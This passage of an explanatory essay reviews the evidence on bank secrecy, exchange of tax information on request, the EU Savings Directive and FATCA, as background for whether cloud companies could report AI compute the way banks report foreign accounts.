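# Automatic exchange of financial account information under the Common Reporting Standard, and whether it could be a model for reporting AI compute

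## Hidden foreign accounts and exchange on request, up to 2009

Automatic exchange of financial account information is an arrangement between governments in which banks identify customers who live abroad, and tax authorities send the account details to those customers' home countries every year without being asked. More than 100 countries take part. Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel (2026), in *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?*, put the yearly total at over 100 million accounts holding more than $10 trillion. Governments set up the arrangement because tax offices had long had difficulty learning about accounts in countries where they have no powers.

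People who think about international agreements on AI study the response to hidden foreign accounts because such an agreement would face a similar problem with compute. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run AI systems, counted in chip-hours or floating-point operations. A government that had agreed to limit large training runs would want to know whether its firms were renting chips abroad, perhaps in a haven, a jurisdiction whose rules attract people or firms that want to escape the rules of another. Cloud companies could conceivably report such customers the way banks report theirs. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how bank reporting came about and how well it has worked.

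### Tax residence and bank secrecy

Most countries tax the people who live there on their income from anywhere in the world. The legal term for this tie between a person and a country is "tax residence". A resident of France who earns interest from a bank in Zurich owes French tax on it, just as she would if the bank were in Lyon.

Tax authorities could find out much less about accounts in tax havens than about domestic ones. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) explain that a French bank automatically reports a household's capital income to the French authorities, which makes hiding it impossible, whereas a Swiss bank made no such report, so the French authorities had to rely on what the taxpayer declared. Bank secrecy laws made this gap very hard to close. Some havens made it illegal for banks to disclose customer information to any outsider, including the haven's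 own authorities. Others refused to sign agreements on sharing information. Either way, as Johannesen and colleagues point out, the owner's home tax authority had almost no way to learn of an undeclared account.

Many customers also held their accounts through shell companies. A French saver could set up a company in Panama or the British Virgin Islands in a few minutes and have it hold the Swiss account. Banking statistics then attributed the deposit to the company's country instead of France. Johannesen and Zucman calculated that in early 2011 almost a quarter of all bank deposits in tax havens nominally belonged to owners in other havens.

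Owners had declared only about one offshore account in ten, according to evidence that Johannesen and colleagues review. The figure comes from a few early cases in which tax authorities could compare offshore banks' customer lists with tax returns, so it is a rough guide to offshore accounts as a whole.

Economists can't count hidden wealth directly, so they infer it from gaps in official statistics. Suppose a German resident keeps shares in a Luxembourg fund at a Swiss bank. Luxembourg's statisticians record that a foreigner owns the shares. German statisticians don't know that the owner is German, and Swiss statisticians leave the shares out because the owner isn't Swiss. As a result, the world's countries together record more securities owned by foreigners than securities their own residents own abroad. In *The missing wealth of nations*, Zucman (2013) used such gaps, together with Swiss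 data, to estimate that households kept around 8% of their financial wealth in tax havens, or about $6 trillion in 2008, and that three-quarters of this went unrecorded.

Later estimates are of the same order. *Who Owns the Wealth in Tax Havens?* arrived at the equivalent of 10% of world GDP, with a very wide spread: a few percent of GDP for Scandinavia, about 15% for continental Europe, and 60% for the Gulf countries and some Latin American economies. The newest series, by Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, has offshore wealth climbing steeply in the 1980s and 1990s and then staying broadly stable relative to world GDP. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, give the level in that series as around 7% of households' net financial wealth. (The 7, 8 and 10 are percentages of different things, so they conflict less than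 they seem to.)

People can hold wealth offshore and still pay tax on it if they declare it. EUobserver's *Global 'billionaires tax' could raise €236bn, report finds*, an article on a study by the EU Tax Observatory, puts untaxed wealth in havens at 9% of world GDP until 2015 and at 3 to 4% since. The earlier figure would be most of the wealth held offshore.

The owners of hidden foreign accounts are mostly very rich. A study of leaks and tax amnesties that Johannesen and colleagues cite found that the richest 0.01% of households own about half of Scandinavians' offshore assets. Research on the United States, Colombia, Argentina and Denmark found similar patterns. The lost tax is therefore mostly owed by the richest households, and losing it can make the tax system much less progressive than its official rates imply.

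### When hiding income pays

Economists usually start from a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, in which the taxpayer treats evasion as a gamble. Suppose she owes tax T on the income from a foreign account. If she declares the income, she pays T. If she hides it, she pays nothing unless the tax office finds out, which happens with probability p, the detection risk. If caught, she pays the tax plus a penalty of f times the tax, or (1+f)T in total. Hiding the income therefore costs her p(1+f)T on average, which is less than T when p(1+f) is below 1.

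With a penalty equal to the tax, f is 1 and the break-even detection risk is one half. Doubling the penalty lowers it to a third. If the detection risk is only 1%, the penalty has to reach 99 times the tax before cheating stops being cheaper on average, and it's hard to imagine an ordinary tax code with penalties like that. With a tax bill of €20,000, a penalty equal to the tax and a detection risk of 5%, hiding the income costs €2,000 on average. Real taxpayers are less neutral about risk than this calculation assumes. A person who dislikes risk stops cheating somewhere below the break-even point, and some people wouldn't cheat at any odds. Still, it's fairly clear from the arithmetic that a government can't do much by raising f when p is tiny.

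Third-party reporting, in which a bank or an employer tells the tax office what it has paid someone, raises p, the probability that evasion is detected. The office can compare the reported figure with the taxpayer's own, and a mismatch exposes underreporting. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a stratified, representative sample of more than 40,000 individual filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

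The audits found evasion rates of between 0.2 and 0.9% on income that a third party had reported, and about 37% on income that only the taxpayer had reported. These figures are from the working-paper version, which the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010); the published article has somewhat different numbers but a similarly large gap. The researchers concluded that evasion is low in rich countries more because cheating is difficult than because people are morally reluctant to cheat. The prospect of a likely audit also raised later tax payments substantially.

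Audits can only measure evasion that auditors can trace, and a Danish auditor in those years would have had trouble tracing a secret account in Zurich. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about foreign accounts. It suggests that income from an undeclared foreign account belonged with other self-reported income, but was even less likely to be discovered than self-reported domestic income. A bank's report also doesn't raise the chance of detection if nobody acts on it. Johannesen and colleagues found only a modest detection risk in South Africa even after foreign banks' reports had begun to arrive.

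### Exchange on request

Tax authorities can pass information across a border in three ways. In exchange on request, one authority asks another about a named or identifiable taxpayer. In spontaneous exchange, an authority that finds something that may affect tax in another country passes it on unprompted. In automatic exchange, authorities send information on all reportable accounts at fixed intervals, without a request or prior suspicion. Exchange on request was the more common form before FATCA, the 2010 American law that makes foreign banks report the accounts of United States taxpayers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, also pressed tax havens to adopt exchange on request as the standard.

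France and Switzerland agreed to exchange on request in August 2009, when they amended their tax treaty. A request under the amended treaty typically begins when French inspectors suspect a particular resident, perhaps because of a tip-off or an odd transfer in a domestic audit. They document the suspicion, and the French competent authority, the office authorized to exchange tax information with other states, writes to its Swiss counterpart about that person. The information must be "foreseeably relevant" to the enforcement of French tax law, a test that all the havens copied into their treaties word for word from the OECD's model tax convention.

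If the request passes, the Swiss authority gets the records from the bank, and secrecy law no longer prevents this. A shell company doesn't protect the owner at this stage, because anti-money-laundering rules already require the bank to know who ultimately owns the assets it manages. The Swiss authority then sends the records to France.

Johannesen and Zucman explain that the "foreseeably relevant" standard allowed only narrow requests. France could not ask for a list of all its residents with money in Switzerland. It had to identify a specific taxpayer and present a well-documented suspicion of tax evasion. Because bank secrecy hid the account's existence from the French authorities, the procedure worked best in cases they had already partly solved by other means.

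Requests were correspondingly few. From 2006 to 2010 the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, while one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had named a different one of those clients, fewer than 5% of them would have been named. If that were a client's chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be about twenty times the tax to make hiding the account unprofitable.

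Defenders of the OECD standard replied that even a small chance of detection may deter people, and that exchange on request was much better than no exchange. A surge in treaty-signing in 2009 and 2010 made it possible to test this claim.

### The treaties of 2009

The OECD had been urging tax havens to sign information treaties since the late 1990s, and most of them had declined. In April 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions. The OECD listed 42 non-compliant havens and required each to sign 12 treaties to comply. Within five days all of them had promised to sign, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which counted towards the 12 but did not help the countries that were losing tax.

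A French case from the following months gives an idea of what the treaties might do to behaviour. Someone secretly taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager as they discussed two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland now that the French treaty was in place, and too risky to bring it home. He proposed Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had made no such commitment to France. (The tapes became public, and the money eventually went back to France.)

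Johannesen and Zucman wanted to know how many others had reasoned like him. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world, gave them confidential quarterly figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home country, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland. For each pair of a home country and a haven, they compared the change in deposits once the pair had a treaty with the change in pairs without one. They controlled for fixed differences between pairs and for shocks that affected all pairs in the same quarter.

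A treaty reduced the deposits that the partner country's residents held in the haven by about 11%. Companies own a good part of such deposits and had no reason to react to a treaty about personal tax. If tax evaders own about half of the deposits, which is the study's working assumption, their deposits fell by about 22%. That is a larger drop than the harshest critics of exchange on request expected, but most of the evaders' money stayed in the haven.

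The money that did move seems mostly to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with that country, but did not raise them in havens that had one. Consistent with this, total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, while their distribution changed. Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard, lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60%.

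Two checks support the causal reading. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, and havens had not picked partners whose deposits were already shrinking. The evidence for shifting is more fragile. It disappeared when the analysis allowed for separate yearly shocks to every home country and every haven at once, although a modest fall after treaties remained. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of what foreigners kept in Switzerland, and they assign each account to its nominal owner, so an account that a Frenchman holds through a Panamanian company counts as Panamanian. Deposits behind such companies may have fallen by as much as 45% after a treaty, but this rough estimate rests on an assumption about who the real owners were.

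Some owners might have left their money in place and begun to declare it. Switzerland published the share of interest that EU residents chose to disclose to their home tax offices, and this share rose no faster for the 15 countries that had signed a treaty than for the 12 that had not. French residents declared about a tenth of their Swiss interest in 2011. The OECD counted almost €14 billion in extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that this corresponds to about $350 billion of newly declared assets, which is substantial but small compared with $6 trillion.

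They put much of the blame on the threshold of 12 treaties, which left evaders with plenty of havens that no treaty with their home country covered. It also rewarded havens for signing as few treaties as they could, because clients leaving the more cooperative havens would come to them. They proposed a comprehensive agreement that bound all havens. They thought such an agreement could end bank secrecy if the exchange were automatic, but they left open whether a tax withheld by the haven's banks, without revealing the customer's name, might work as well.

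## The EU Savings Directive, 2003 to 2015

The EU Savings Directive, which applied from July 2005, was the first large scheme of automatic exchange. Most member states told one another each year which of their residents had earned interest abroad, and how much. A few member states, along with Switzerland and most of the other tax havens that took part, taxed the interest instead and did not share the names.

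The Council of the European Union adopted the *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings* (2003/48/EC) on 3 June 2003. According to the European Parliament's *Taxation of savings income in the form of interest payments* (2003), the directive was part of a "Tax Package" that also included a directive on interest and royalties paid between associated companies.

### Who reported, and on what

The "paying agent" had to report the interest. This was the business, usually a bank, that paid interest to a saver or collected it for her, wherever the borrower was. If a bank in Dublin collected the interest on an American bond for a customer in Lyon, the Dublin bank was the paying agent, since it dealt with the customer directly and could find out who she was.

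For customers who opened accounts from the start of 2004, the bank took the name and address from a passport or identity card and added a tax number or a date and place of birth. For older customers, it could use the information it already had on file. Customers with an EU passport who claimed to live outside the Union had to provide a certificate of tax residence from the country where they claimed to live. Otherwise, the bank treated them as residents of the state that had issued the passport.

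The bank then reported the customer's identity and residence, the account number and the interest to its own tax authority, which had to forward the report to her home state within six months of the end of the tax year. The minimum report did not include the account balance.

The scheme covered only interest paid to individuals resident in another member state. The Directive defined interest fairly broadly, to include the interest built into the price of a bond when the owner sold it, and income from investment funds that held more than 40% of their assets in debt (25% from 2011). It did not cover dividends, pensions or insurance benefits. The Council also exempted many bonds issued before March 2001, until at least the end of 2010, to avoid disrupting the market.

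### The withholding option

Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg did not have to send reports at first, although they received them from the other member states. The official reason was "structural differences". Instead of reporting, their paying agents withheld tax on interest paid to customers in other member states, at 15% for the first three years, 20% for the next three and 35% after that. The government that collected the tax kept a quarter and passed the rest to the customer's home state.

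The exemption was supposed to be transitional. But it would end only after Switzerland, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Monaco and Andorra agreed to exchange information on request, and the Council decided unanimously that the United States was committed to doing so too. Each of the three exempt countries could therefore veto the end of its own exemption.

Member states worried that savers would move their money out of the Union, so they made the start of the scheme conditional on equivalent measures in those five countries and in the British and Dutch dependent territories. Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, counts 15 offshore centres that joined, most of which, like Switzerland, chose to withhold tax. The Directive's preamble also named the United States as a place to which capital might flee, but American participation was not a condition, and the scheme started without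 it.

Suppose a Danish saver has €100,000 in a Luxembourg bank and earns 3% interest, or €3,000 a year. If she wants to stay anonymous, the money is divided as follows.

| From | Rate | Withheld | Sent to Denmark | Kept by Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | 15% | €450 | €337.50 | €112.50 |
| July 2008 | 20% | €600 | €450 | €150 |
| July 2011 | 35% | €1,050 | €787.50 | €262.50 |

Denmark receives €787.50 in the last period and doesn't learn whose interest it came from. The saver could avoid the tax by authorising her bank to report her, or by showing it a certificate from her own tax office that identified the account. If the bank had already withheld tax and she declared the interest, Denmark had to credit the tax against her bill and refund any excess. Savers who declared their interest therefore lost nothing, and the tax fell on people who didn't want their governments to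 know about their accounts.

It was still a good deal for many of them. The top Danish tax rate on interest in 2005 was 47%, so declaring the €3,000 would have cost our saver up to €1,410. Staying anonymous cost €450, and her risk of detection was about as low as before. A Greek saver, on the other hand, owed only 10%, or €300, and would have paid less by declaring. At a withholding rate of 35% the same was true in many more countries, as the median top rate among the OECD countries in Johannesen's sample was 27%. (This ignores the back taxes and penalties that an owner might face on coming forward.)

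Whether the tax was a good policy depended on how evaders reacted. If they did nothing, their governments would collect money from rich people who had previously paid none, with no loss of efficiency. If the owner of an account like the Danish one began to declare it, that would bring in another €960 in 2005, but if the account left the scheme, the two governments would lose €450.

### Ways out of the scheme

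In a 2008 report that Johannesen cites, the European Commission described several ways to avoid the Directive, including putting the account in a company's name. The rules applied to interest that a bank paid directly to an individual, so a saver who bought a Panamanian company and transferred her account to it was no longer covered. Her bank may well have known who owned the company, but the Directive did not require it to act on that knowledge. A narrow provision did cover certain bodies without legal personality inside the Union.

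Savers could also switch to assets that the directive did not cover, such as the exempted older bonds or structured products that banks sold, whose returns did not legally count as interest. Klautke and Weichenrieder, in a 2010 study that Johannesen discusses, compared the exempt bonds with similar taxable ones. If evaders had had no good alternative to the exempt bonds, they would have bid up the price and accepted a lower return. The returns were no lower, which suggests that evaders had other ways to avoid the directive that were about as good.

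The simplest course was to move the money. Singapore, Hong Kong, Panama and Macao were all outside the scheme.

### What happened to Swiss deposits

Johannesen studied how much of this had happened, concentrating on Switzerland, whose banks managed around a third of the world's offshore household wealth. Swiss banks released information to foreign authorities only in criminal cases, and failing to declare income was not in itself a crime under Swiss law. Switzerland taxed interest at 35%, but foreigners avoided the tax with fiduciary deposits, in which the Swiss bank placed the client's money with a bank abroad. About 90% of foreign-owned deposits were fiduciary. An evader could therefore pay no tax on the interest in Switzerland or at home until 1 July 2005, when the Directive's 15% tax took effect and covered fiduciary deposits too.

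Johannesen took his deposit figures from the same Bank for International Settlements statistics as the study of the 2009 treaties. Total foreign deposits in Switzerland grew faster after 2005 than before, so the total shows no sign of an effect. (An earlier study by Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, which used national accounts, deposit and revenue data, had found no measurable effect.) Johannesen instead compared deposits from the 15 older EU members with deposits from countries outside the EU, whose residents did not have to pay the new tax. He left out the newer members because they were joining other agreements with Switzerland at almost the same time. He also left out deposits that nominally belonged to other havens.

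The two groups of deposits had followed very similar paths since 1995, but in 2005 EU deposits fell by 30 to 40% relative to the others and did not recover. Almost all of the drop came between April and September, in the quarters just before and after the tax began. The baseline regressions give drops of 25 to 36%, while versions that allow for people who moved early give 30 to 39%. Differences in income growth, trade, interest rates and exchange rates don't explain the result. The fall also appears separately in dollar, euro and sterling accounts, though it is weaker in Swiss franc accounts.

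It is hard to think of another event that would have affected only EU depositors in exactly those six months. The evidence for other havens is weaker. Deposits in Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man fell by about 15 to 30% in most versions of the analysis. In some of the more demanding versions, the estimated fall was only 7 or 8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

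The response was large given how little was at stake at first. A 15% tax on 3% interest comes to 0.45% of the deposit per year. Johannesen calculates that a 1% cut in the interest evaders kept reduced Swiss deposits by 2 to 2.5%. If evaders owned half of the deposits, as the treaty study also assumed, they removed 60 to 80% of their money from directly held accounts. Some may have been anticipating the later rates of 20% and 35%, but even so, getting out of the scheme can't have cost very much.

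### Where the money went

Some of it seems to have stayed in Switzerland under another name. Swiss deposits that nominally belonged to owners in Panama rose by 129% relative to Panamanian deposits in countries outside the scheme. That comparison uses only nine pairs of countries, and a broader one that includes deposits from other havens gives increases of 64 to 98%. Panama had no large financial industry that might explain the increase, but it had a thriving trade in shell companies, and its secrecy laws kept even its own government from learning who owned them. However, Johannesen found no such increase for the British Virgin Islands, the other main supplier of companies to Swiss banks' clients.

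Later work supports the conclusion about shell companies. Johannesen and colleagues describe the tax as widely circumvented through them, citing the Swiss study and two working papers. One is Omartian's *Do Banks Aid and Abet Asset Concealment* (2017), which draws on the Panama Papers, the leaked files of a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies for clients worldwide. The other is Roussille and Martinez-Toledano's *Tax evasion and the "Swiss cheese" regulation* (2024).

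Other money moved to places outside the scheme. In Johannesen's preferred estimates, EU deposits roughly quadrupled in Macao and Panama, the only non-participating havens for which he had figures by depositor's country. An alternative method gives much smaller increases that could be due to chance, but it drops the several cases in which a country's residents began with no deposits. The quadrupling started from a very low base, so it accounts for only a small part of the money that left Switzerland and the other participating havens. The data don't cover Hong Kong and Singapore, which would have been more obvious destinations. In the preferred estimates, EU deposits also grew by about a third in ordinary countries outside the scheme, a group that includes the United States.

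There was no direct record of whether savers brought their money home, so Johannesen looked for signs of it using differences in tax rates. A Greek who moved her savings from Zurich to Athens in 2005 would have paid 10% tax instead of 15%, while a Dane who moved hers to Copenhagen could have paid as much as 47%. If many people had repatriated their money, deposits should have fallen more for residents of low-tax countries. He found no statistically significant difference and concluded that repatriation mattered little. He is probably right, but the test is weak. It rests on about 25 countries, and in one set of estimates deposits fell by around 40% at the Greek tax rate and only 20 to 24% at the Danish rate, which is the pattern repatriation would produce.

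EU residents let Swiss banks report about 6% of their interest in 2005 and about 11% in 2007. Many of these people had presumably already been declaring the income and allowed the reporting to avoid being taxed twice, so the number who started declaring it must have been very small.

### Revision and repeal

The Commission took up Johannesen's findings and referred to them 18 times, according to *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation*, the University of Copenhagen's own publicity. In 2014 the Council revised the Directive so that banks would have to identify the owner of a shell company and apply the rules if that owner lived in the EU (Directive 2014/48/EU, as listed in the Irish terminology database Gaois).

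The revision had little time, if any, to change what banks did, because the Council repealed *Council Directive 2003/48/EC of 3 June 2003 on taxation of savings income* (2003) on 10 November 2015. By then the EU had written the new international standard into another directive, according to *PANA hearing of Jean Claude Juncker*, a paper from Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament.

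The Common Reporting Standard of 2014 is much broader than the Directive. As Johannesen and colleagues describe it, banks report dividends, the proceeds of sales and account balances as well as interest. They must also identify the people behind holding companies, and they can't withhold a tax instead of reporting a customer's name. All the major offshore banking centres have signed up.

Johannesen had recommended making such measures as broad as possible, because evaders seemed to switch hiding places so readily. His evidence is good on shell companies and reasonably good on places outside the scheme. But his figures covered only deposits, so they don't show how many savers switched to shares or structured products. The case for reporting all financial income therefore rested more on the obvious incentive to switch than on any measurement of how many people had done it.

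## FATCA and the bank as reporter, 2010 to 2014

The US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010 to help pay for a jobs bill. The EU Savings Directive had needed the consent of places that profited from secrecy, but FATCA applied directly to foreign banks. Each foreign institution could either agree to report its American customers to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States.

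### What a bank had to agree to

Section 1471 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires anyone who makes a "withholdable payment" to a foreign bank, custodian or investment fund to deduct 30% of it, unless the institution has an agreement with the US Treasury. Under the agreement, the institution uses checks that the Treasury prescribes to identify its accounts that belong to United States persons, and reports those accounts every year.

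The report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer identification number, the account number, the balance, and the total amounts paid in and out. If a person's deposit accounts at a bank total $50,000 or less, the bank does not have to report them.

A participating bank must also deduct 30% from American payments that it passes on to customers who won't identify themselves, or to institutions that have no agreement, so a bank in Macao without an agreement can't avoid the tax by collecting its American dividends through a participating bank in London.

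Congress also dealt with shell companies. If the account holder is a foreign company, the bank reports each American who owns more than 10% of it, or each American with any stake if the company is an investment vehicle. Section 1472 of the Internal Revenue Code extends the 30% tax to payments to other foreign companies, unless they name their substantial American owners or certify that they have none. On paper, these rules closed the shell-company gap that had weakened the Savings Directive.

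The Treasury's regulations seem to have reopened part of it. *Too Many FATCA Loopholes!* (Byrnes, 2014) summarises a report in which the staff of a US Senate subcommittee complained that the regulations created exceptions with no basis in the statute. Banks could ignore most information they kept only on paper. They could also treat an account opened by an offshore shell entity as non-American, even when an American taxpayer owned the entity.

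### The bank's arithmetic

Withholdable payments include interest, dividends and other regular income from American sources. The statute also covers the full proceeds from selling American shares and bonds, so a bank that sold a $10 million bond for what it had paid would have lost $3 million. The Treasury kept postponing the tax on proceeds and proposed dropping it in December 2018, so in practice the tax has fallen on income.

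Suppose a bank in Singapore receives $1 billion a year in American interest and dividends, some for itself and some for customers. Without an agreement, it loses 30% of that, or $300 million, to withholding. The bank also has 2,000 American customers with $500,000 each and earns 1% a year on their money, or $10 million. Suppose it would lose all of that income if it began to report, and would spend another $20 million a year on compliance. Refusing to sign then saves the bank $30 million a year and costs it up to $300 million. Refusing would save it money overall only if its American payments were below $100 million a year.

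The $300 million is an upper limit on the extra cost, because the United States already taxed some dividends paid to foreigners at up to 30%. But the bank would find it hard to get the money back. Section 1474 of the Internal Revenue Code lets a bank without an agreement reclaim tax on its own income, without interest, only to the extent that a tax treaty entitles it to a lower rate. The bank recovers half if the treaty rate is 15%, and nothing if there is no treaty. Customers who own the income can apply for refunds under the ordinary rules. But a Danish customer with American shares would probably have found it simpler to change banks, so a bank that refused to sign also risked losing much of its business with non-American customers.

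Getting rid of American customers did not solve the problem, since the tax applied to any institution that had not satisfied the Treasury, whether or not it had American customers. To escape, a bank had to stay out of American securities altogether, both for itself and for its clients. A village savings bank might manage that, but a bank that sold international investments could not. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American think tank, makes the same point in ITEP's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)*, where it calls the tax a steep price given the country's role in finance. (Anyone who wanted foreign cloud companies to report on their customers would need comparable leverage, and access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate.)

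Most institutions signed up. *The Long Arm of the U.S. Tax Law* (Belnap, Thornock and Williams, 2018) compared a commercial database of financial firms with the IRS's list of participants and found only 18 of 5,488 firms missing from the list. The paper is a preliminary draft, with little more than half of the matching done. Official withholding figures also suggest high participation. They come from *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. In 2018 the FATCA tax applied to about $2 billion of the $132 billion of income subject to any American withholding rules, and payers withheld $536 million of that $2 billion.

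The cost of participation to the banks is less clear. In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion under a Unilateral FATCA Regime*, Dharmapala (2016) had shown in theory how the law could produce high participation and also make financial services more expensive. Belnap and colleagues compared deposit-taking banks with real estate firms and other financial companies before and after each country's agreement with the United States. Relative to those firms, the banks' yearly profits fell by an amount equal to 1.2% of their assets. That is more than half of the average profit in the sample, and would come to $1.2 billion a year for a bank with $100 billion in assets. Scotiabank in Canada, which is several times that size, reportedly spent almost $100 million on its whole reporting system, so the estimate probably includes the effects of other things that hurt banks in those years, such as low interest rates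 and new capital rules.

### Secrecy law and the intergovernmental agreements

IRS officials told the inspector general that most countries would not allow their financial institutions to disclose account holders' information to the IRS. In such cases, the statute required the bank to ask each customer for a waiver and to close the account if the customer refused. However, some countries' laws also limited banks' ability to close accounts or withhold the tax. A bank in such a country had to either break domestic law or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States to withholding.

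The Treasury solved this by negotiating with governments after all, offering them two types of intergovernmental agreement. Under Model 1, a bank in Lyon reports its American customers to the French tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS. The bank is then following French law, and the exchange has the same kind of legal basis as other exchanges between tax authorities. The bank also doesn't have to close the accounts of uncooperative customers, as long as the United States receives the information about them. Under Model 2, which Switzerland and Japan chose, the foreign government changes or waives its own rules so that banks can report directly to the IRS.

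By June 2020 there were 99 Model 1 and 14 Model 2 agreements. TIGTA counted about 34 million account reports for 2016 to 2019. Of these, 87% came from Model 1 countries, 9% came from Model 2 countries, and most of the rest came from institutions in countries with no agreement.

Only five countries had signed by January 2013, when the Treasury issued its final regulations. Belnap and colleagues report that tax havens were more likely than other countries to sign, and signed sooner. They suggest that havens had more to lose. This is nearly the opposite of what happened after 2009, when havens gained by holding out. Under FATCA, a haven that held out exposed its banks to the 30% tax, and much of its economy might depend on those banks.

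### What the United States promised in return

Under Model 1A, the reciprocal version of Model 1, the IRS also sends data to the partner country, though the two sides do not send the same information.

| | Partner country sends | United States sends |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit accounts | Balance and interest | Interest, for individuals who earned more than $10 |
| Investment accounts | Value, income and sale proceeds | Dividends and other income from American sources |
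| Accounts in a foreign company's name | Names of the Americans who control it | Nothing about the people who control it |

If a Frenchwoman owned a Delaware company with $5 million in a Miami bank, Model 1A would not require the United States to report the account to France. But if an American owned a French holding company with an account in Paris, the French authorities would send the IRS his name and the account balance.

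In the agreement, the United States acknowledges that the exchange should become equivalent and commits to pursuing regulations and supporting legislation to that end, but it does not promise that Congress will pass the legislation. Congress has not done so, and the United States has also stayed outside the Common Reporting Standard. The Treasury could obtain much more than it gave because its partners mainly wanted relief from the 30% tax. A country whose market foreign banks did not need could hardly have obtained the same terms.

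### What happened to American money abroad

An American who hides money abroad can still invest it in American shares through a fund in Luxembourg or Panama, and official statistics then record the purchase as foreign investment in the United States. Economists call this "round-tripping". If FATCA made round-tripping riskier, investment from tax havens into American shares should have fallen.

Investment from tax havens into the United States fell by an average of $7.8 to $15.3 billion, according to *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (de Simone, Lester and Markle, 2020). Andrews (2019) reports in *Good News and Bad News on Tax Evasion*, an article for Stanford's business school, that the larger figure is a drop of about 21% from 2012 to 2015. Investment from havens worldwide fell by about $57 to $78 billion.

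These statistics record which haven the money came from, not who owned it, so round-tripping is an inference. American prosecutors were also pursuing Swiss banks at the time, and the IRS was offering amnesties to people who came forward. Both would have discouraged hidden accounts even without FATCA. Still, the fall in the investments that round-trippers used is decent evidence that many of them reacted to the threat of exposure.

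Some American tax evaders may have moved their money into assets that banks don't report. De Simone and colleagues found that after 2012 house prices were about 4.2% higher in countries that let foreigners buy freely than in countries that restricted them. They also found that art and antiquities accumulated faster in the Geneva Freeport, a customs-free warehouse, than imports did in comparable Swiss cantons without a freeport. The art evidence is suggestive, but it is hard to believe that American tax evaders raised average house prices in whole countries by 4% when buyers from everywhere else were in the same markets.

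### What the IRS did with the reports

Congress's tax economists expected FATCA to bring in $8.7 billion from 2010 to 2020. The IRS spent about $574 million on the law in that period. In its 2022 audit, TIGTA could attribute only $14 million in tax assessments to FATCA, all of it from ordinary examinations. The IRS had also sent 847 letters through two campaigns set up to use the data, but the campaigns had produced no assessments.

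The main purpose of FATCA was to make people declare their accounts before anyone had to examine them, and TIGTA lists the resulting increase in compliance as unknown. The $14 million is therefore not a measure of FATCA's total benefit. But the audit shows how little the IRS did with tens of millions of reports.

Part of the trouble was that the IRS could not tell whom many of the banks' reports were about. American taxpayers with substantial foreign assets must list them on Form 8938, filed with their tax returns. The IRS planned to compare these lists with the banks' reports, using the taxpayer identification number on both. Only 44% of the reports for 2016 to 2019 had a valid number, while 48% had an invalid one and 7% had none.

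Banks could not always get a customer's taxpayer identification number. According to *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, a consulting firm told auditors that customers gave incomplete numbers, refused to give them, or had never had one. Some Americans had left the country as small children before their parents applied for a number. Without it, the IRS had to match people by name, address and date of birth, which banks and taxpayers might not record in the same way.

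The Treasury and the IRS gave banks in Model 1 countries until the end of 2019 to find missing ID numbers for older accounts. Until then, the banks had to supply dates of birth, ask customers for the numbers every year and search their own electronic records. The IRS later introduced codes that banks could use to explain a missing number, and it extended the relief again in 2024 (McLoone, 2024, *IRS Extends Relief For FATCA Filings Without ID Numbers*).

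Even successful matches were difficult to interpret. For 2018, the IRS identified 1,205 tax returns on which people had declared almost $16 billion in foreign accounts, while banks had reported $173 billion for the same people. TIGTA treats the $157 billion difference, about $130 million per return, as a sign of possible underreporting. But the IRS had told the auditors that it couldn't supply accurate balances because of currency conversion errors and misplaced decimal points, so these errors may account for some of the difference.

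Congress also did not pay for the staff and computers the IRS needed to use the large flow of information FATCA created. GAO found that the IRS had delivered only 7 of the 31 capabilities in its FATCA plan, for lack of funding, and had then stopped using the plan. TIGTA later identified over 330,000 taxpayers who appeared not to have filed Form 8938 and might owe $3.3 billion in penalties, though data errors and reasonable excuses would reduce that sum.

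### Americans who lost their accounts

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, which almost no other country does. If an American teacher has lived in Lyon for thirty years, her account at a local bank therefore counts as foreign, and the bank must report it if it is above the threshold. If the bank doesn't want to deal with the IRS rules for one salary account, it can ask her to close the account.

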